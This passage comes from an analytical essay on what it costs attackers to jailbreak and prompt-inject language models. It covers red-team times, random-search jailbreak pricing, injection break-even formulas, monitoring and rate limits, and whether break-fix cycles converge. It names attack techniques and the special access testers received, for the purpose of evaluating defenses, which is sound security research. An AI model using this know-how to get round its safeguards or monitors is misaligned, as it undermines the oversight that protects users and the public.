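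Testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the newer model required a new one. The comparison therefore shows that the second developer made progress by blocking the quickest route. It doesn't show that inventing a jailbreak had become 40 times harder, because nobody had to invent one for the older model. Someone who obtained the jailbreak that took seven hours could probably have used it within minutes too, until the developer fixed the weakness.

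### What the hours include and leave out

Jailbreak times for the latest models from different companies range from about 30 minutes to five hours, according to Davies, who leads the institute's red team. The subject of the request makes a larger difference. The model that took five hours to jailbreak on biology took 10 minutes on other topics. AISI found that some harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

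Attackers broke models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, about as quickly as poorly defended closed ones. Users of an open model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't patch copies on other people's computers.

Davies called hours a "pretty rough metric", but they can be converted into wages to compare them with other costs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that most of the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about $108 an hour, so the seven-hour jailbreak cost roughly $800 in wages. This wage understates how scarce the skill is, because many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies.

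The institute's testers also have help that criminals lack. OpenAI has given them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the private reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI has also switched off some enforcement during tests. An outsider would probably need longer, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. Even so, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

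*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said AISI aimed to publish regular editions, but the institute's list of posts shows no second edition through late October 2026. Its main publication on attack costs this year was the automated method it announced in February. Most of the newer attack times come from companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. In a summary of OpenAI's next system card, the security vendor Penligent writes that the institute found universal hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

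These results are about hacking, so they don't extend the earlier comparison, which was about biology. To measure a trend properly, the same team would have to attack successive models on the same subject with the same access.

### Pricing a jailbreak in dollars

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has tried to measure the cost of an attack in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, such as role-play, encoded text and false claims of authority, into complete attacks. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer wrote 500 more. They tested the combinations on four companies' models, using requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject area.

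The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, the researchers were 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

An average taken over 63 jailbreaks is misleadingly low for an attacker who needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries combinations one at a time. This attacker tests each on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests to confirm that they are reliable. The expected cost is roughly

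*p* × [8 + *k*(103 − 8)] × *n* × *r*

where *p* is the price of a query, *k* is the share of combinations that pass the quick test, *n* is the number the attacker expects to try before confirming one, and *r* is a correction for near-duplicates. If one combination in ten passes the quick test, the attacker uses an average of 17.5 queries per combination instead of 103.

This attacker would pay $206 for hacking requests to Grok 4.5, and one who skipped the quick test would pay $954. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a price of $24 for the same model and subject, which appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The choice of definition can change the price by a factor of 40, which is as large as the gap between the institute's two models. The models ranked in the same order under every definition the researchers tried, so the figures are better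 for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

A skilled attacker can avoid most of the spending. Of the red teamer's 500 combinations, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. An expert could therefore expect to succeed within one or two tries, while random search would need about 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini.

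The prices cover model usage and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The attacks were static, so the $14,200 figure doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts. That sum would pay for about 130 hours of work at the institute's wages. The institute broke versions of GPT-5.6 in far less time, although it had special access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave also worked on the leaderboard.

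### When a reusable attack pays

Discovery is only part of an attacker's calculation, because a working attack can be used many times. An attack on *N* targets pays if

*N*(*sV* − *c*) > *D*

where *D* is the cost of finding the attack, *c* is the cost per target, *s* is the success rate and *V* is the value of a success.

Suppose an attacker emails a prompt injection to 100,000 people. It works half the time, each success is worth $1 and each email costs one cent. Before the cost of discovery, the attack earns 100,000 × ($0.50 − $0.01), or $49,000. Google DeepMind paid at most about $10 to find a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0. At that cost, nearly all of the $49,000 is profit. If defenders raise the discovery cost a thousandfold, to $10,000, the attacker still makes $39,000, only about a fifth less.

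Cutting the success rate to 1% does stop the attack. Each email then earns one cent on average and costs one cent to send, so the attacker can't recover the original $10, however many emails go out. This threshold is *c*/*V*, so it falls as the prize becomes more valuable. If each success were worth $100, an attack that worked 1% of the time would still earn $99,000 before discovery costs, and defenders would have to cut the rate to 0.01% to stop it.

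A high discovery cost matters more when the attacker can't reuse the attack for long. In the original example, an attacker who spent $10,000 finding the attack needs about 20,400 targets to break even, while one who spent $10 needs 21. If the company detects and blocks the attack after 5,000 emails, the first attacker loses $7,550 and the second makes $2,440. Making attacks harder to find is therefore much more useful to a company that also detects them quickly, because otherwise the attacker can spread the discovery cost over so many targets that it hardly matters.

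### The cases side by side

The table gives the cost figures from these tests and from the earlier cases. A dash means that the researchers published no comparable figure.

| Attack | Queries | Dollars | Skilled work | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, Gemini 2.0 | – | Under $10 | – | Google DeepMind |
| Injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro with one of seven added defenses | Median of 14 to 46 | – | – | Nasr and colleagues |
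| Injection, Qwen3.6-27B before / after SecPO training | Mean of 109 / 227, successes only | $5.92 / $34.90 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Biology jailbreak, older / newer model | – | – | 10 minutes / over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| Hacking jailbreak, GPT-5.5 | – | – | 6 hours | UK AISI |
| One high-risk jailbreak, Claude's January 2026 classifiers | 198,000 | – | About 1,700 hours | Bounty participants and Anthropic |
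| Automated jailbreak, Claude's classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | Months of development | UK AISI |
| The same method, GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | Included above | UK AISI |
| Random search, Grok 4.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | $58 / $278 | – | FAR.AI |
| Random search, Claude Fable 5 / GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Over $14,200, none found | – | FAR.AI |

No row reports all three kinds of cost in full, and the gaps can be misleading. For example, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, so they had little reason to calculate what their queries cost.

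Anthropic's classifiers look very expensive to beat in one row of the table and very cheap in another. The two tests may have used different versions, but the main difference is that the $330 figure excludes months of research. That research can be reused, and once UK AISI had its method, a jailbreak for another company's classifier cost only $210 in queries.

The cheap attack also produced imperfect answers. Graders checked them for specific technical details, and those from the jailbreak of Claude's classifiers scored 25.5% on average, rising to 68% with better prompting. Answers from the jailbreak of GPT-5's classifier averaged 75.6%.

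Testers and companies paid for everything in the table. Defenders often pay far more than attackers. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI spent searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost about $1 million, or 5,000 times as much as the $210 attack. OpenAI can spread that expense over its many customers, but it says GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards can also get in the way of harmless users. It says these safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones.

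### What makes attacks cheaper again

Publication can reduce the effort of finding a jailbreak to almost nothing, as in the institute's 10-minute test. Companies respond by patching prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact copies to work less well, so they wrote new versions of the ideas they found in papers, code repositories and forums. CNAS and Anthropic's draft severity scale would both rate a jailbreak as more severe the more people can copy it.

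Attacks can transfer between models, as Gray Swan's contests also showed, so an attacker can use one discovery against several companies. In FAR.AI's tests, some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every subject, while others helped only in some cases. The red teamer had not tuned the 500 combinations to any particular model, so an attacker who tuned them might succeed more often.

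AI also reduces the skilled work an attack requires. Franco used software to make hundreds of thousands of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". In Google's experiments, a stronger attacking model beat targets that had resisted weaker attackers. Davies said the institute's own attacks had become more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress.

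An increase in the cost of finding an attack may therefore be temporary. If better and cheaper AI halved that cost every year, a tenfold increase would disappear in a little over three years. The actual rate is unknown, because nobody has published the price of the same attack on the same safeguards over several years.

### What makes them more expensive

Like account bans, rate limits mainly hinder attacks that need many queries. If a company allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need almost two years to make the 660,000 queries in the institute's attack. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in a week, but would have to obtain the accounts and keep the company from linking them. Such a limit would hardly affect an injection that takes 14 queries to find.

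According to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, the company reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its hacking monitors, first with software and in some cases with human reviewers. It may then watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each of their own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. The company acknowledges that this approach is imprecise, since legitimate security work can look like an attack.

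OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

Detection can cost an attacker more than a lost account. If the chance of getting caught is *q* and the resulting loss is *L*, the attack pays only if

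*N*(*sV* − *c*) > *D* + *qL*

The same monitoring will deter some attackers far more than others, because *qL* may be much larger than *D* for someone who could go to prison but close to zero for a government's hackers working from their own country.

### Whether higher costs deter real attackers

The tests measure how hard an attack is, but real attackers may respond to difficulty very differently from testers. Companies pay red teamers and bounty hunters to keep going where a criminal might give up. The attackers whose logs Talos recovered seem to prefer easy methods, but the logs don't show what they would have done if claiming to have permission had stopped working.

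*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, though it gives no data on how often this happens. If the argument is right, the cost that matters is the lowest one among the models that can do the job:

*D* = min(*D*₁, …, *D*ₘ)

In FAR.AI's results, the cheapest model to jailbreak costs an attacker $58. Raising the cost for GPT-5.6 Sol to a million dollars wouldn't change that, because the attacker could still use the cheaper model. Biology is an exception. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, so an attacker who relied on random search would gain nothing by switching.

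To find out whether safeguards deter people or only divert them, a company could count suspected attackers before and after strengthening a safeguard. A fall in the count might mean that the attackers had gone elsewhere, so researchers would need the same counts from rival companies. Even the combined counts would miss anyone running an open model on a private computer.

Attackers who don't seek money fit the formula less well. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes how cells of the armed group Boko Haram have used AI models for tasks such as troubleshooting explosives, and have trained one another to jailbreak them. Such a group may value success so highly that it would consider an attack worthwhile at any realistic discovery cost. It can still fail to find one if the search takes more money, skill or time than it has. A $14,200 search might be too expensive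 for a lone extremist but not for an organized group, and once one cell finds a jailbreak, it can train the others to use it.

Making attacks harder or more expensive may help mainly by delaying determined attackers. The institute calls the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice the "adaptation buffer". During that time, companies can fix software flaws and governments can prepare. Open models limit how long the buffer lasts, because attackers can remove their safeguards. Timm and colleagues similarly used a jailbroken copy of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful test requests. In mid-2026 the institute found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so even perfect safeguards on closed models might delay hackers by only about that long.

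## Whether repeated rounds converge on a robust model

Delaying attackers by a few months would matter less if repeated rounds of attack and repair eventually produced a model that nobody could break. Whether the rounds converge depends on whether convergence means that known attacks stop working, that new attacks adapted to the repaired model succeed less often, or that successful attacks cost more to find.

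In nearly every case, known attacks became less effective. Phi-3, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's later models resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. This is the easiest result to achieve, because the developers already had the attacks when they made the repairs.

The results for new adaptive attacks are mixed. A new search for attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 almost every time in one scenario, but SecPO's training cut the success rate of such a search by about 90%. *ARES* (2026), a study of automated red teaming and repair, reports that the rate at which red teaming found failures fell from 63.5% before the repair to 4.3% in a second round. Many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests, and trying to remove such failures typically makes a model refuse too many legitimate requests. A different kind of attacker might find failures at a higher rate than 4.3%.

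Evidence on whether attacks take more effort is also mixed. UK AISI's experts needed much longer to break the newer of two models, and SecPO raised the price of a successful injection about sixfold, but Google found no consistent rise in the number of queries its attacks on Gemini needed. Even when attacks take more effort, a patient attacker can still succeed every time.

These comparisons mostly cover one or two rounds. Even Claude's classifiers, which have the longest published record, have been through only four designs. The comparisons therefore can't show whether improvement continues, levels off or reverses over many rounds.

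### When finding and fixing would finish the job

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out conditions under which the rounds would eventually stop every attack. They start with a fixed list of *N* attacks. In each round, testers have at least a probability *ε* of finding any given attack that still works. Developers fix everything the testers find, and no later update undoes a fix. The chance that at least one attack still works after *t* rounds is then at most

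*N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*

which shrinks toward zero. With 1,000 attacks and an *ε* of 1%, about 990 rounds give 95% confidence that none is left. With a million attacks and the same *ε*, about 1,680 rounds are enough.

The number of rounds needed can depend heavily on how many attacks each fix covers. Suppose each round turns up one attack, chosen at random from 1,000. If developers fix only that attack, they need about 7,500 rounds on average to fix all 1,000. If the attacks belong to 20 families of 50, and each fix stops a whole family, they need about 72. This is a strong argument for fixes that block a technique instead of individual wordings.

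Language models don't fit the assumptions well. Longer inputs and new tools keep adding to the list of possible attacks. Majumdar and Chavan proved that if the list grows forever, at every moment some attack may still work, even if developers eventually fix each one. Testers who keep using the same technique may also have no chance of finding certain attacks, and later training can weaken earlier safety training.

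Defenders may not need to finish the job, however. In the second part of their analysis, Majumdar and Chavan consider an attacker and a defender racing to find the same flaw. The attacker doesn't bother to search if

*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*c*

where *m* is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes the flaw before a break-in, *μ* is the rate at which the defender ends a break-in, and *v* is what each day of access is worth to the attacker. One unit of search effort costs *c* and finds flaws at the rate *r*. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.1. A defender who takes an average of five days to find a flaw and two days to end a break-in just reaches the threshold, since 1/5 × 1/2 is 0.1. If the defender could end break-ins in one day, finding the flaw could take ten.

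The result assumes that attackers know these rates and care only about profit. If finding flaws is expensive enough, a company loses less by accepting some break-ins than by paying for full deterrence.

### What the elicitation theorem proves

Bullwinkel and colleagues base their doubts about training partly on a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). As Microsoft summarizes it, a long enough prompt can elicit any output that a model has some chance of producing. The theorem itself concerns kinds of behavior, such as making hostile statements, and depends on several assumptions.

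Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

*P*₋ is an ill-behaved source, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of *P*₋ before any prompt. The theorem assumes that *P*₋ behaves badly whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable, so that each new sentence from *P*₋ is more likely under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, by an average of at least *β* per sentence on a logarithmic scale.

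The proof works like updating the odds of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the model continues in the ill-behaved way are

*α*/(1 − *α*) × *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*)

If the attacker writes the prompt in the style of *P*₋, each sentence typically multiplies these odds by at least *e*^*β*. However small *α* is, enough sentences will outweigh it. On a scale where behavior runs from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), a prompt of

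(1/*β*)(ln 1/*α* + ln 1/*ε* + ln 4)

sentences can bring the whole model to within *ε* of the bad behavior assumed for *P*₋. If *α* is one in a billion, *β* is 5 and *ε* is 0.1, that is about five sentences. Making *α* a thousand times smaller adds fewer than two more.

These values of *α* and *β* are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. When they tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat, a few sentences were enough to turn its behavior negative.

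The theorem rules out making a model unbreakable just by making bad behavior rarer. But it also gives a prompt length at which an attack is guaranteed to work, and defenders can increase that length. Training can do this by reducing *α*. A safety instruction at the start of the prompt increases the length roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as well-behaved text, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps very little, adding less than one sentence when *β* is 5.

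Typing a few extra sentences takes an attacker almost no effort, so the main difficulty is finding the right ones. The proof takes them from *P*₋, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model that they had trained to misbehave, and an attacker with a similar open model might do the same. The theorem also guarantees only that the model's next sentence will be bad, whereas many dangerous requests need a long and accurate answer. It doesn't cover separate filters or limits on what an agent can do. The theorem is therefore compatible with the aim of raising attacker cost, but it doesn't show that the cost will be high.

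Safety training may make bad behavior easier to trigger in one respect. Wolf and colleagues estimated that *β* was five times as large for the safety-trained Llama model as for the version without that training. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formula, a fivefold rise in *β* would cancel the benefit of reducing *α* from one in 100 to one in ten billion. They tested only two behaviors, used approximations of the two sources, and presented this effect as a conjecture.

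### Training as a game between attacker and defender

More hopefully, Liu and colleagues modeled training as a game and proved that a defender in equilibrium with its attacker would answer every prompt safely. *MAGIC* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a stricter equilibrium that accounts for the defender seeing the prompt before answering. In this equilibrium, the defender must give its best answer to every possible prompt, including those its attacker would never send.

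Both theorems concern all possible prompts, but training can test only the ones that the attacker tries. If *S* is the set of prompts searched and *r*(*y*) is the safety score of the defender's answer to prompt *y*, then the most that training can establish is

*r*(*y*) ≥ 0 for every *y* in *S*

A model could satisfy this condition and still fail on every prompt outside *S*. When both sides stop improving, the developers can't tell whether no successful attacks remain or the attacker has just stopped finding them.

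The training itself limits the search in some ways. Liu and colleagues' attacker rewrites requests the researchers supply and earns a reward for preserving each request's intent. Training also penalizes it for straying too far from the text the original model would write, which probably discourages strange-looking attacks. These rules help keep the training stable and relevant, but a real attacker doesn't have to follow them.

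SecOPD, which resisted one adaptive attacker and then failed against another, shows how much can lie outside a single attacker's search.

### The lesson of image classifiers

Researchers have much longer experience with attacks on image classifiers, in which an attacker slightly alters a picture so that the software mislabels it. Training on attacks prepared in advance did not protect classifiers against new ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers optimized the attacks inside the training loop, and only against the class of attacks used there.

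This method, the standard form of adversarial training for images, looks for model parameters *θ* that minimize

E[ max₍*r* ∈ *S*₎ *L*(*f*_*θ*(*x* + *r*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *r* is the attacker's change and *L* measures the error of the classifier *f*. At each step, the software searches the set of permitted changes, *S*, for the one that most increases the current model's error. It then adjusts the model to resist that change. In one common test, *S* allows every color value in the picture to move by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people barely notice.

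Even this narrow problem remains unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust of the 98 models in the test just described sorts small photographs into ten categories and labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Under attack its accuracy falls to 75.28%, so an attacker can still cause errors on about 18% of all pictures, in addition to those the model already mislabels.

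Robustness to one class of changes can also conflict with robustness to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) analyzed a simple task with one strong clue and many weak ones. Small changes to every clue can reverse the weak ones, so a classifier has to rely on the strong clue to resist them. But a single large change can reverse the strong clue, and resisting that requires relying on the combined weak ones. They proved that no classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of change, can be better than guessing.

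Their experiments showed a milder version of the same conflict. Training on several kinds of change at once usually raised the error rate by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training on each kind separately. In the worst case, a model trained to read handwritten digits under three kinds of attack got only about half the digits right. Combining slight rotation with small pixel changes also did more damage than either alone.

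Language models are harder to train this way. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that almost any text could be an attack, so researchers have no natural way to limit *S*. There is also no exact formula for harm that software could maximize. Developers can put an attacking model inside the training loop, but they can't know how close its attacks come to the worst possible ones. SecPO's success fits the lesson from image models, because its developers optimized attacks against a model during training. The lesson also implies that a different class of attack might still succeed.

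Rando and colleagues acknowledge an argument that jailbreaks could be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to pick the right category every time, while a language model only has to avoid certain behavior. The language model can always do this by refusing, but a model that refuses too much is useless, a limit that *ARES* describes.

### Estimating what remains

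A red team that can't prove it has found everything can still estimate how much it is missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which software looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. If a team has *n* successful attacks and *f*₁ of them use a technique that appears only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new technique is

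*f*₁/*n*

If 12 of the 1,000 attacks found so far each use a technique that appears in no other attack, about 1.2% of further finds would use a new technique. The estimate comes from setting aside each attack in turn and comparing it with the other 999, in which case only those 12 would look new.

The estimate is rough for a collection of this size. A result cited in *STADS* implies a typical error of no more than about three percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees, with 95% confidence, a margin of about 16 points either way, which would fall to 1.6 points with 100,000 attacks.

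Ecologists use a related method to estimate how many species they haven't seen. In red teaming, if *f*₁ techniques appear exactly once and *f*₂ appear exactly twice, the number still missing is at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 12 techniques seen once and eight seen twice, at least about nine are missing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts these methods to machine-learning systems in use, also counts situations with too little data. A red team could similarly treat a technique as poorly covered if it has only one or two examples.

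Both estimates depend on what the team counts as a technique. If it counts every rewording separately, almost every attack it finds will look unique. PIPETTE's dictionary of techniques is one way to keep the count consistent.

A more serious problem is that the Good-Turing guarantees assume independent finds from a source that doesn't change, whereas an adapting attacker uses earlier results to choose what to try next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied the same problem in fuzzers that learn as they run. In these fuzzers, the chance of finding a particular error rises over time, so the usual estimates substantially understate the risk. Reaching the intended level of safety might take orders of magnitude more testing time than those estimates indicate. The paper develops estimators that account for this, but for a program that stays the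 same throughout the test.

In a break-fix cycle, the developers also change the system. If they block every technique in the collection, every later success will use a new technique, rather than the estimated 1.2%. Attackers who notice that familiar methods have stopped working will also put more effort into unfamiliar ones. The estimate is therefore most useful for deciding when to end a round. If 300 of the 1,000 attacks use a technique seen only once, the search clearly isn't finished. If only 12 do, this attacker has few new techniques left, and the team should probably try a different attacker.

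### New faults and new models

Repairs can also add faults, as Meta's repair of Prompt Guard may have done. Suppose a product starts with 100 faults, and each round removes half of them and adds five new ones. The number falls to 55, then to about 33, 21 and 16, and eventually settles at ten. In general, if each round removes a share *f* of the faults and adds *k* new ones, the number approaches

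*k*/*f*

Better red teaming raises *f* and lowers this level, but the level reaches zero only if repairs stop adding faults. The rounds can therefore converge on a model that still has faults.

A company may also replace the model before the number of faults settles. If it did so after four rounds and the replacement had 100 faults, the count would jump from 16 back to 100. Real replacements don't start from scratch, because developers can reuse old attacks, automated tests, training data and filters. But the new model may have abilities that nobody has attacked, and tests built from old findings won't cover them.

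Replacing models also makes convergence hard to measure. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it, so outside researchers may not know which version they are attacking. If an attack that worked in March fails in June, researchers may be unable to tell whether the company repaired the weakness, replaced the model or added a filter.

### Whether prompt injection will go the way of the buffer overflow

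Bullwinkel and colleagues forecast that developers would contain prompt injection as they had contained the buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to run malicious code.

Patching individual programs was only part of the response. Languages such as Java and Rust normally check that a program stays within the memory set aside for its data. Compilers, which turn source code into working programs, can place a secret value beside that memory and stop the program if the value changes. Operating systems prevent the computer from running data as code, and they load programs at unpredictable addresses. The compiler and operating system protections leave the faulty code in place but raise attacker cost by making it harder to exploit, even when nobody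 has found the flaw.

Agents have some comparable protections, such as CaMeL's interpreter, which blocks actions outside the user's plan somewhat as a safe language blocks writes outside the permitted memory. But a computer can check exactly whether a write fits in memory, and it has no such test for whether the user would want the agent to follow an instruction in an email. The forecast is therefore more plausible for assistants with narrow, predictable tasks than for general agents that have to act on what they read. Retraining a model against the latest injections is closer to patching, which was not enough on its own for buffer overflows.

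Long-established software hasn't run out of flaws either. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an AI company's red team reported that its model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Developers had been patching many of these products for decades. The report attributes much of software's earlier protection to a shortage of experts looking for flaws, and says automated discovery has removed that shortage. A long period with few discoveries may therefore mean that few capable people were searching. But these products constantly gain new code, so the finding doesn't prove that unchanged code never runs out of flaws.

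*After Cheap Discovery* argues that the main constraint is now what companies do with the flaws they know about. It proposes measuring the share of identified flaws that a company fixes before it ships a product, which nobody currently tracks. AI companies could publish the same figure for their red teams' findings, which would show how often a break leads to a fix before release.
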